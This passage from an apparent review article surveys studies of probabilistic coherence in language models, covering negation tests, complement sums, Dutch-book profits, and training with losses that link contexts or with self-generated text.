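The prior, likelihood and posterior belong to different strings, because the likelihood puts the author first and the posterior puts the evidence first. Multiplying each conditional probability by the probability of what comes before it gives

observed − expected = ln [P(evidence, then Austen) / P(evidence, then Shakespeare)] − ln [P(Austen, then evidence) / P(Shakespeare, then evidence)].

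The test checks whether two sentences favour Austen over Shakespeare by the same factor in either order. If the sentences stand for events, Bayes' theorem guarantees this, because "A and B" is the same event as "B and A". As strings, however, the two orders are different texts, so the probability axioms allow the factors to differ.

Even a model at the exact minimum of log loss could fail the test. Suppose writers who have named Austen state a preference for social observers ten times as often as writers who have named Shakespeare, but stating that preference first raises the odds of naming Austen rather than Shakespeare only threefold. The expected update is then ln 10, or 2.30, and the observed update is ln 3, or 1.10. Both can match the text exactly, because different people may write the two kinds of passage. The ratio of the updates is 0.48, about the same as the largest Qwen model's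 slope. Nobody has counted these frequencies, so it is unknown how much of the measured gap comes from the text.

The positive correlations are still informative, because a model can pass the test only by connecting Austen with social observation in both directions. Neither prompt explains the connection, so it has to come from the model's parameters. In the reversal curse experiments, models that had learned invented facts in only one order could not recall them in the other order at all. Ordinary text presumably connects famous authors with their subjects in both orders, which would make the task much easier.

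The trend with size is the best evidence so far that shared parameters bring a base model's answers closer to coherence. Size is not the only cause, since the Llama model with 1.24 billion parameters has a higher correlation than the GPT-2 model with 1.61 billion, and almost the same as the Pythia model with 12 billion. The correlation also rises with scores on four of six standard benchmarks, but this is not independent evidence because larger models tend to score higher on those benchmarks too.

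Imran and colleagues also tested four Pythia models at several points during training. The correlation tended to increase with the number of training steps, but the trend was not statistically significant. This comparison is the closest the study comes to testing whether further training on log loss makes a given model more coherent, and the result is inconclusive.

### Negation, exclusion and implication

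Richardson and colleagues tested twelve pretrained models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3 and Qwen3 families, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They built simple sentences from two databases, WordNet for categories and YAGO for facts about people and places. They then used a language model to remove sentences that were ungrammatical, ambiguous, obscure or false. This left 307 to 975 items, depending on the test and the model.

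After the rescaling by the number of plausible alternatives, the readout estimates whether a word is an acceptable continuation of a context. An item passes if these estimates satisfy a logical rule better than if each were 0.5.

| Test | Example | Contexts compared | Items passed, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "A golden retriever is a dog" or its negation, not both | two | 15.9–23.1% |
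| Transitivity | If a golden retriever is a dog and every dog is a mammal, a golden retriever is a mammal | two | 35.2–81.0% |
| Implication | If a golden retriever is a dog, it is a mammal | one | 45.2–82.8% |
| Exclusive categories | A golden retriever is a mammal or a reptile, not both | one | 48.7–68.2% |
| Exclusive places | Paris is in France or in Germany, not both | one | 9.1–31.5% |

Only the negation and transitivity tests compare predictions in different contexts. The others compare two words that could follow the same context, such as "mammal" and "reptile", so the fact that log loss doesn't link predictions across contexts cannot explain failures on those tests.

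The negation result is the most relevant and, at first sight, the worst. Let a be the estimate for the positive sentence and n the estimate for the negated one. The item passes if a(1 − n) + (1 − a)n > 0.5, or equivalently (2a − 1)(2n − 1) < 0, which holds exactly when one estimate is above 0.5 and the other is below it. A pair that adds up to 1 therefore passes unless both estimates are exactly 0.5, so uncertainty cannot explain the failures. Both estimates were on the same side of 0.5 in 77% to 84% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from independent coin flips.

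Model size made almost no difference. The pass rate was 18.5% for the smallest Gemma model and 19.2% for the largest, and 23.1% for the smallest Llama model and 22.7% for the largest. Richardson and colleagues tried two other ways of rescaling the probabilities, and the negation scores stayed between 8.5% and 20.9%.

The readout can produce such failures even in a model that handles negation perfectly. "Dog" is an acceptable next word after "A golden retriever is not a", because the sentence may continue "dog for a small flat", so a good predictor should rate it as plausible there as well as after "A golden retriever is a". Because the two contexts share a subject, many other words connected with that subject will also be plausible in both. The test shows that the models' next-word predictions do not reverse when "not" is added, but it does not measure how they would answer "Is a golden retriever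 a dog?" and its negation.

### Why larger models scored lower on implication

Larger models generally did worse on implication and transitivity. Between the smallest and largest Gemma models, the pass rate fell from 79.7% to 45.2% on implication and from 81.0% to 40.4% on transitivity. The Llama and Qwen families show the same trend, except that the transitivity pass rate rose slightly between the second-largest and largest Qwen models.

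The implication scores come from estimates for items that each pair a specific word with a broader one, such as "mandarin" and "fruit" for a satsuma. Every mandarin is a fruit, so the claim that the satsuma is a fruit cannot be less probable than the claim that it is a mandarin.

| Models compared | Average for the specific word | Average for the broader word | Items where the broader word scored higher |
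|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 270M → 12B | 0.53 → 0.70 | 0.70 → 0.45 | 64.7% → 30.1% |
| Llama-3, 1B → 8B | 0.73 → 0.70 | 0.66 → 0.50 | 45.2% → 33.2% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B → 14B | 0.59 → 0.65 | 0.76 → 0.62 | 67.1% → 46.5% |

One item begins "Ctenocephalides Felis is a type of", using the Latin name of the cat flea. The smallest Gemma model gave "flea" 0.07 and "insect" 0.78, while the largest gave "flea" 0.83 and "insect" 0.03. Every flea is an insect, so if these numbers were probabilities of the two claims, someone betting at the larger model's odds could be made to lose money for certain. Yet the larger model's answer evidently reflects more knowledge of the animal. Writers who know what it is usually call it a flea, so a model with a lower log loss should give "flea" more probability, which leaves less for "insect" because both words compete for the same position. Rescaling weakens this competition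 but does not remove it, since few alternatives are plausible when a model is confident of one word.

The decline with size therefore seems to reflect better prediction of text, which the readout scores as worse reasoning. Richardson and colleagues likewise warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. The result does not contradict the trend Imran and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different relations.

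Some of the other failures may reflect only uncertainty, because the score treats the events as independent. A model that gave "mammal" and "reptile" 0.3 each for an unfamiliar animal would be coherent, because the animal might be neither, yet the item would fail. On transitivity, estimates of 0.7 for each premise and 0.5 for the conclusion are also coherent, since the conclusion's probability only has to be at least 0.4. They fail because 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 is 0.245, and the product must be below 0.125 to pass. Coherent answers to the implication items cannot fail in this way, except when both are exactly 0.5.

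The scores for exclusive places also depend heavily on the rescaling method. Gemma-3-12B passed 23.8% of these items with the main method, but 44.4% and 59.4% with the two alternatives. The negation scores vary much less across methods, but all three methods estimate plausibility as a next word, so they share the weakness described above.

### Opposite outcomes as stated probabilities

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) directly tests the complement sum in base models. Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 short scenarios about matters such as exams, business and health, and asked models for the probability of a good outcome and, separately, of its opposite. The models answered in whole numbers from 0 to 100. They ran each question ten times and excluded answers of exactly 50 from the analysis. They tested eleven base models and their post-trained versions using the same procedure.

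| Model | Mean complement sum, base | Mean complement sum, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.146 | 1.090 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.876 | 0.786 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.004 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.161 | 1.021 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.161 | 0.999 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.663 | 1.073 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.936 | 1.187 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.019 | 1.219 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.969 | 1.122 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.825 | 1.360 |
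| Mistral-Small-24B | 1.080 | 1.052 |

The base models' results differed from 1 by 0.12 on average, some above and some below. Larger Llama models were mostly closer to 1, but among the four Qwen3 models, the two largest were furthest above it. Some of the results are weak because many answers were not in a usable format. The usable share was only 11% for the Mistral base model and about 60% for the two largest Llama base models, compared with at least 91% for the others.

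These are also averages in which sums above and below 1 cancel, so Qwen3-4B's 1.004 could come from coherent answers or from equal numbers of sums of about 1.3 and 0.7. In Cho and Koshiyama's main experiment, which used 16 post-trained models, each model's sums for single scenarios had a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.12.

Post-training lowered the sums for the five Qwen models and raised them for the four Llama models. Across all eleven models, five sums moved closer to 1 and six moved further away. The average distance from 1 was 0.14 after post-training, slightly more than before. A violation in a post-trained model is therefore poor evidence about its base version, where the violation can differ in size and even in direction.

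When a base model states a probability, it is predicting the number a writer would put there, so the violations are not direct evidence of what log loss does to the probability of a claim. If writers overestimate the chances of both success and failure in such scenarios, a good model of their text will too.

*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* traces incoherence to next-token prediction. The study asked four models for the probabilities of the events in 24 pairs, such as rain and cold on a random day in England, and of their combinations. The models' errors resembled people's. For example, coherence requires the probability of "A or B" to equal the probability of A plus that of "B but not A", but the models' probabilities for the latter two tended to add up to more than their probability for "A or B".

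To explain this, the study uses a model of human judgement in which people combine N imagined cases with a prior centred on 0.5, whose strength is β. If θ is the coherent probability, the average answer is

(N × θ + β) / (N + 2β).

With N = 8 and β = 1, probabilities of 0.30 for A and 0.20 for "B but not A" become 0.34 and 0.26. These sum to 0.60, but the probability of "A or B" stays at 0.50. The probabilities of A and not-A still sum to exactly 1 because they move towards 0.5 by the same amount, so a test of complements alone would miss this kind of incoherence.

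The explanation may be right about the pattern, but the experiment cannot show that log loss causes it. Two of the models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, were post-trained. The other two were the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, and the study does not specify whether they were base or chat models. All four received a system message with instructions, which suggests that the LLaMA-2 models were chat models. The mathematical argument also assumes that the number a model writes matches its underlying probability for the event, but log loss only rewards predicting what a writer would put.

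### Calibration and coherence in one base model

None of these studies measured both calibration and coherence on the same questions. Imran and colleagues' prompts have no correct answers because they aren't about any real person's favourite author. Cho and Koshiyama's scenarios have no recorded outcomes. Richardson and colleagues used facts with known answers, but tested whether the estimates satisfied logical rules, not how often claims with a given estimate were true.

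Calibration on both forms requires a mean complement sum of 1. The base version of Qwen3-14B had a mean sum of 1.161, so its average probability for at least one form was wrong by 0.08 or more, whatever the true outcomes. Its stated probabilities were therefore both incoherent and miscalibrated, so they do not illustrate the main argument, which concerns calibrated answers that still conflict.

A direct test would need claims with known answers, each asked in a positive and a negated form in separate prompts. Researchers could read the first-token probabilities of "Yes" and "No", check the calibration of each form, and compute the complement deviation for every item. If both forms were well calibrated but the deviations were large, a real model would show the same incoherence as the example with 1,000 patients. The worked examples in the prompt would need equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" answers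 for both forms, so that they did not bias the model toward either answer.

### Post-trained models for comparison

Post-trained models range from nearly coherent to badly incoherent. In Andrews and Sarkar's test with stock returns, the guaranteed Dutch-book profit was 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Since this profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent set of answers, making the Mistral model's answers coherent typically required changing at least one of them by about 0.2. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005 of the 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B.

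These models often follow simple rules more easily than rules that link many answers. Cho and Koshiyama found that five post-trained models broke the conjunction rule in 0% to 10% of cases. When a scenario became gradually more or less favourable, the probability should have moved steadily with it, but the same models' answers reversed direction in 27% to 47% of items. A low rate of conjunction errors is only limited evidence of coherence, because many incoherent answers satisfy the rule.

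Andrews and Sarkar tested the effect of logical links while keeping the number of questions fixed. Each set had eight events, four about single returns and four about combinations of returns. In linked sets, some of the combinations together made up one of the single-return events, so their probabilities had to add up to its probability. This was true of all four combinations when they involved two stocks, and of two of the four when they involved two days. In the other sets, the combinations were spread over different single-return events. The profit was higher for the linked sets by 0.001 with two stocks and by 0.002 with two days.

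Violations of the law of total probability vary between problems in a similar way. In *Latent Coherence*, the average gap between a model's direct answer and the one implied by its other answers was largest for Claude Haiku 5.5, at 0.37 log-odds, or about nine percentage points near a probability of 0.5. When the problem was a plain calculation with every number stated in the prompt, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055. With verbal evidence about a claim with several linked parts, the gap reached 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Haiku.

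Asking the same questions in three wordings separated stable conflicts from noise. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both had an average gap of 0.26, but for different reasons. GLM's gaps mostly changed direction with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Averaging would not remove Gemini's gaps, which tended to persist across wordings.

Asking related questions together has a much larger effect. *From Prompts to Posteriors* tested three post-trained models on 30 sets of forecasting questions, covering complements, events that include other events, and different descriptions of the same event. When each question had its own chat, more than half of the sets allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. When each set's questions shared one chat, 10% of the sets allowed one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and only a single set did for Gemma-4-31B. These results count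 even tiny violations, so they are consistent with the small profits that Andrews and Sarkar found for the best models.

Coherence depends on which questions share a prompt, as well as how many. In Andrews and Sarkar's experiment, GPT-OSS-120B was more coherent when asked about an event and its complement together, but less coherent when asked together about events with a looser logical connection.

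*From Prompts to Posteriors* concludes that models can apply the rules of probability but lack a common representation that persists across conversations. Log loss could produce part of this difference between coherence within a conversation and across conversations. In a single dialogue, earlier answers are in the context of later ones. A writer who has just given an event a 70% chance will usually give its opposite 30%, so log loss rewards a model for predicting that number. It provides no such reward when the first answer is in another prompt. However, the three models are post-trained, so the experiment cannot separate this effect from the effects of post-training.

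Estimates read from a model's internal states look more coherent. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers on these states to estimate whether a statement is true, false or neither. They tested single statements and conditional statements ("Given x, P") in 12 instruction-tuned models. The median change needed to make the estimates coherent was only 0.015 to 0.062, depending on the subject. But they trained the classifier for conditional statements on labels from the same three-valued logic that defines coherence in their test, so some of the coherence may come from the classifiers and not from the language models.

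## Training experiments that add a link between contexts

If models give incoherent answers because log loss never compares two contexts, training that links contexts should make their answers more coherent, while more training that scores each answer separately should not. Researchers have linked contexts by adding a term to the loss or by training a model on text it generated. Most used post-trained models or small models trained on artificial text.

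### Incoherence between two formats

Dragonevskiy first measured the incoherence of four small instruction-tuned models, using 600 sets of related claims about real facts and invented objects. The models answered in a Russian yes/no format and an English true/false format. A third format, with numbered options, proved unreliable. He had decided in advance to abandon the project if the median Dutch-book profit within a format was below 0.05 for every model. No median exceeded 0.024, so the incoherence was negligible by his criterion.

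He accepted this verdict but then examined the same data in other ways:

| Model | Median profit, all sets | Median profit on negation, Russian / English | Mean profit between formats | Claims with a profit above 0.25 between formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.024 | 0.472 / 0.165 | 0.151 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.000 | 0.177 / 0.001 | 0.021 | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0001 | 0.038 / 0.105 | 0.064 | 13.3% |
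| SmolLM3-3B | 0.019 | 0.052 / 0.117 | 0.070 | 7.5% |

The overall medians are low because they include many sets on paraphrase, conjunction and transitivity, which the models rarely violated. The profit between two formats is half the difference between their probabilities, so the smallest model's mean profit of 0.151 corresponds to an average difference of 0.30 between its probabilities for the same claim. Some of this difference may reflect weaker Russian, since the formats differed in language as well as in answer form.

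The 7B model's violations varied by subject. On negations and paraphrases, the median profit was zero for claims about capitals and people's ages, but 0.43 for the heights of mountains and 0.48 for the lengths of rivers. The maximum profit for two answers is 0.5, so on rivers the model typically gave near-certain answers that contradicted each other.

The incoherence between formats resembles what Theorem 7 predicts for a text whose authors have different styles. As Dragonevskiy acknowledges, finding this pattern after the fact does not test the theorem.

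### Three losses for the same model

Dragonevskiy then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with three losses, in ten runs each:

- The task loss is log loss on yes/no answers about real facts.
- The anchored loss adds 0.5 × (p − t)², where p is the model's probability for a claim and t is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.
- The linked loss adds to both of these 0.3 times the profit from bets on a claim and its negation, or on one claim in two formats.

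Only the linked loss compares answers from different contexts. Every 200 steps, he scored the model's accuracy and coherence on separate validation questions, then kept the best version from each run. This selection favoured coherence under all three losses. The table shows average results on claims that did not appear in training. He did not report accuracy for the anchored loss.

| | Before training | Task loss | Anchored loss | Linked loss |
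|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean profit between formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |
| Median profit on negation | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | | 84.8% |

The task loss greatly improved accuracy but not coherence. Its small increases in both profits are within the variation between runs. To see how this can happen, suppose all answers are close to 0 or 1, 83% are right in each format, and the errors in the two formats are unrelated. The formats then disagree on 2 × 0.83 × 0.17 = 28% of claims, and each disagreement allows a profit of nearly 0.5. The average profit would be 0.14, close to the results for the task loss and the anchored loss. At 85% accuracy it would still be 0.13, far above the 0.041 measured with the linked loss.

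### Why the anchor helped with negation

The anchored loss scores each answer separately, yet it reduced the profit on negation by a factor of 2.4. It could do so because it scored both a claim and its negation against the same fact. If n is the probability of the negation, then

profit on negation = |p + n − 1| / 2 = |(p − t) + (n − (1 − t))| / 2.

The profit is therefore at most the average size of the two errors. If the anchor brings both answers to within 0.1 of the truth, the profit cannot exceed 0.1, even though the loss has no term that compares the two answers.

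The same reasoning applies to two formats. If a claim has probability r in the Russian format and e in the English one, the profit is |(r − t) − (e − t)| / 2, which is at most the average error. The anchor probably covered both formats. Dragonevskiy does not state this directly, but he applied the anchor to the claims used in the bets, which included bets between formats, and he gave paraphrases the same t.

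In that case, the anchored loss already rewarded agreement between formats on the real facts it covered, because it is lowest there when both answers equal the truth. The profit of 0.137 on new claims would be a failure to generalise rather than a gap in the objective. This weakens Dragonevskiy's conclusion that only a term comparing contexts can remove the incoherence. Such a term may still generalise better, possibly because the penalty also applied to claims about invented objects, which have no known truth value and were not covered by the anchor. He does not report the profit between formats separately for real and invented content, so the effect of this difference is unknown.

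The two measures are also hard to compare, because one is a median and the other a mean. In a repeat of the experiment with Phi-3.5-mini, a model from another family, the linked loss reduced the median profit on negation from 0.086 to almost zero. The mean fell only from 0.221 to 0.076, a factor of 2.9, so many pairs must still have conflicted. The mean profit between formats fell by a similar factor, 2.0. So the very large drop in Qwen's median negation profit probably overstates how much more the penalty helped with negation than with formats.

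### Coherent but uninformative answers

A penalty on incoherence does not rule out the uninformative solutions described earlier, in which a model answers 0.5 to every question or gives confident, consistent answers regardless of the truth.

Both happened in an earlier experiment, in which Dragonevskiy combined the task loss with a stronger penalty and no anchor. The average median profit on negation fell to 0.003, but two of the four runs had chance accuracy on questions that required chaining comparisons, such as inferring that A is taller than C because A is taller than B and B is taller than C. Some answers had collapsed to 0.5, while others had become extreme and consistent with each other but unrelated to the truth. Another run reached a profit of 0.006 and was still 97.5% accurate on these questions, so the same loss could lead to either accurate or inaccurate solutions.

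The anchor raises the loss of the useless solutions. On a claim whose truth is known, always answering 0.5 adds 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 to the loss, and a confident wrong answer adds almost 0.5. With the anchor and the same strong penalty, average accuracy on the chained questions rose from 70% to 95%. In the main experiment, which used a weaker penalty, eight of the ten runs met all the stability criteria, one clearly deteriorated, and one narrowly missed a threshold.

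At 7B, the linked loss was less reliable. The profit on negation fell from 0.118 to zero and the mean profit between formats fell from 0.059 to 0.030, but one of the four runs was only 51% accurate on facts and another narrowly failed the stability criterion. Four later runs with a weaker penalty or a stronger anchor were all stable and were 76% to 80% accurate on facts, though Dragonevskiy describes these runs as exploratory.

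Training the 7B model on the task loss alone gave some indirect support for the missing-incentive explanation. In two of four runs, the model from before training was selected under the selection rule, because the drop in coherence outweighed the gain in accuracy at every later checkpoint.

Near-certain answers pass most coherence checks, which also complicates the original measurements. On the saturation measure described earlier, Qwen2.5-7B scored close to 1, meaning complete certainty, almost everywhere. Even its tenth percentile for each type of question was at least 0.70, which corresponds to an answer of about 0.05 or 0.95. SmolLM3, by contrast, was much more confident about real facts than invented ones. High confidence is reasonable for a well-known capital but not for an invented object whose properties the prompt leaves open. The lower within-format medians of the larger Qwen models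 may therefore partly reflect unjustified certainty.

### How far the effect extends

The penalty also affected rules it did not cover directly. On transitivity, the mean profit fell from 0.0036 before training to 0.0015 with the linked loss, but rose to 0.020 with the task loss. Conjunctions showed no clear change from the untrained model in the earlier experiment without the anchor.

Dragonevskiy tested whether the models had learned only a particular phrase by replacing the Russian for "it is not the case that" with the Russian for "it is false that". With the new wording, the Phi model's median profit was 0.0052 after training with the linked loss, compared with 0.126 after training with the task loss. The linked-loss profit was still several hundred times higher than with the familiar phrase, so some of the effect depended on the wording.

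The penalty used so far requires someone to list which claims are related. In another experiment, a small network had to find the profitable bets among four genuine pairs and four decoys on which no bet could guarantee a profit. It learned to place 75% of its stake on the genuine pairs, up from about half initially. Training the language model against this network left a profit of 0.041 between formats, the same as training with the listed pairs.

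Researchers can also make answers coherent without training, by moving them to the nearest coherent set. When Dragonevskiy did this with the untrained model, accuracy rose from 53% to 61% on claims and their negations but fell from 50% to 47% on paraphrases. The dominance theorem allows this fall because it concerns scores, not how many answers are on the right side of 0.5. If a true claim has a probability of 0.6 in one wording and 0.2 in another, replacing both with 0.4 reduces the total squared error from 0.80 to 0.72 but puts both answers on the wrong side of 0.5.

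Dragonevskiy, who wrote the unreviewed preprint alone, recorded the success criteria before each training experiment, but in his own files rather than a public registry. Every model was instruction-tuned, so the experiments cannot establish that log loss on ordinary text caused the original incoherence. Penalising a quantity can be expected to reduce it, so the penalty's success is weaker evidence for the missing-incentive explanation than the finding that the task loss did not reduce the profit between formats.

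### Losses built from logical rules

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, derive a loss from logical constraints. The model answers a separate prompt about each claim in a constraint. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the constraint holds if the answers are treated as independent. With a as the probability of a claim and n as that of its negation, the loss for the rule that exactly one of them is true is

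−ln[a(1 − n) + (1 − a)n].

This loss compares two contexts, but the expression in brackets is the one behind Richardson and colleagues' score, so the loss also fails to reliably separate coherent answers from incoherent ones. It also rewards certainty even when the evidence does not justify it. The coherent answers 0.7 and 0.3 have a loss of 0.545, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.020, whichever claim is true. A penalty on Dutch-book profit is zero for both pairs.

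Calanzone and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B, apparently in its base version, on facts and rules about seven entities, such as the rule that an albatross can fly if it is a bird. They tested whether its yes/no answers were consistent. In the table, factual accuracy is an F1 score, which combines the share of true facts that the model labelled true with the share of its "true" labels that were correct. Consistency on negation is the share of claims for which the model gave opposite answers to the claim and its negation.

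| Further training | Factual accuracy | Consistency on negation | Average of six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Log loss on facts | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Negation rules | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Facts and implication rules | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| All of these rules | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

How a model learns to answer one form of query can have little effect on how it answers another. The model trained on facts and implication rules answered plain statements almost perfectly but nearly always gave the same answer to their negations. Size did not solve the problem either, since the 70-billion-parameter model scored only 0.13 on negation without further training.

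The results for log loss are less informative than they seem because about 90% of the statements in the training data were false. In a related experiment with a smaller model, Calanzone and colleagues found that training with log loss led the model to call almost every statement false. A model that also calls negated statements false will fail the negation test, but a more balanced training set might correct this.

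Their combined rule also includes much ordinary log loss. It covers a claim known to be true or false, a second claim that the first implies, and the negations of both. Let a₁ and n₁ be the probabilities of the known claim and its negation, and a₂ and n₂ those of the implied claim and its negation. If the known claim is true, only one combination of answers satisfies the rule, and the loss becomes

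−ln a₁ − ln(1 − n₁) − ln a₂ − ln(1 − n₂).

The loss compares contexts only if the known claim is false. The second claim then remains open, and the loss compares a₂ with n₂. Otherwise, each term scores one answer against a known truth. Some of the improvement on negation may therefore come from scoring negated questions, as with Dragonevskiy's anchor, rather than from comparing contexts. Separating the two explanations requires a comparison with a model trained by log loss on the same facts and their negations, but the log-loss model appears to have trained only on plain facts.

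The experiment with the smaller model also suggests that a model can be consistent without a loss that links its answers, if the training data settle most of those answers directly. When training covered only the facts used as premises, the model scored 0.99 on implication with the logical loss and 0.72 with log loss. When training covered 75% of all the facts, it scored 0.98 with either loss.

The added rules may also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. With all the rules, perplexity (the exponential of the average log loss) on Wikipedia text rose from 52.3 to 62.2, which is an increase in log loss of 0.17 nats per token. Calanzone and colleagues conclude that their method does not harm fluency, and training with log loss on facts produced a much larger increase of 0.80 nats. Still, 0.17 nats is larger than any gain Sengupta measured from changes in model design.

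Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, add a different link, between successive contexts of one conversation. They had an instruction-tuned Llama model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the context. If the model is coherent in their sense, its probabilities should not drift on average, because its own answers provide no new evidence. The average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then stabilised. Fine-tuning with a loss that penalises this drift reduced it without lowering accuracy. This loss does not link separate prompts about a claim and its negation.

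### Training on self-generated text

Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, linked contexts without changing the loss. They created an artificial language whose sentences state that one of 200 objects comes before or after another. They then generated 60 training texts, each made up of 100,000 short passages by 15 simulated authors. Each author had a consistent ordering of some of the objects. They trained a separate small model on each text to fill in missing symbols and complete passages. To measure a model's belief that *a* comes before *b*, they hid the word for "before" or "after" and read the probability the model gave to "before".

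After this training, the probabilities of "before" and "after" added up to 1. This rule applies within one context, because both words are options for the same gap. The models followed rules across contexts less well. For example, their answers often changed when the same preceding statements appeared in a different order. The transitivity rule required the probability that a comes before c to be at least the product of the probabilities that a comes before b and that b comes before c. Some models broke this rule in more than 15% of cases.

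That transitivity test is stricter than coherence. Suppose three authors order the objects as abc, bca and cab. Averaging over them gives a probability of 2/3 that a comes before b, 2/3 that b comes before c, and 1/3 that a comes before c. These probabilities are coherent because they average three consistent orderings, but they fail the test because 2/3 × 2/3 is about 0.44, which is more than 1/3. In the experiment, each author ranked only some of the objects, so different authors contributed to different sentences, which could also make the averages incoherent. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, likewise attribute the inconsistency to the model adopting the authors' vote shares sentence by sentence.

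The models then trained for 300 steps on their own output. In each step:

1. The model received 200 prompts made up of statements it strongly believed, and generated five texts from each.
2. The researchers kept sentences from long, high-scoring texts.
3. They hid the word for "before" or "after" in each sentence and trained the model to restore it, adding four sentences from the original text for every ten generated ones.

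Each prediction is still scored separately, but the model's output in one context now becomes the training target in another. If the model assigns high probability to "a comes before b" and "b comes before c", it may generate "a comes before c". The next training step then raises the probability it assigns to that sentence when the sentence appears alone.

Betz and Richardson found that self-training substantially reduced violations of the rules on order and conditional probability, and made transitivity violations less frequent. In their 2022 study, models became more informative as they became more coherent, so the models had not simply moved their answers towards 0.5. Neither result rules out growing overconfidence, because the training rewards the model's strong beliefs whether or not they are true.

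They also taught the models a statement that contradicted something all the authors had agreed on. When the models continued self-training with this statement in 20% of their prompts, they came to believe it without a significant loss of probabilistic coherence. When the models trained on the statement together with a fixed record of their earlier beliefs, their answers became almost completely uninformative, and the measures of transitivity violations more than quadrupled. Training on the statement alone also made the models much less coherent.

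These comparisons are evidence that self-generated text is important for absorbing new information. The earlier improvement is less certain, because the study trained no models for the same 300 steps on the original text alone. The artificial language also has no ambiguity or synonyms and can express only one relation and its opposite, so a model has far fewer query forms to reconcile than in ordinary language.
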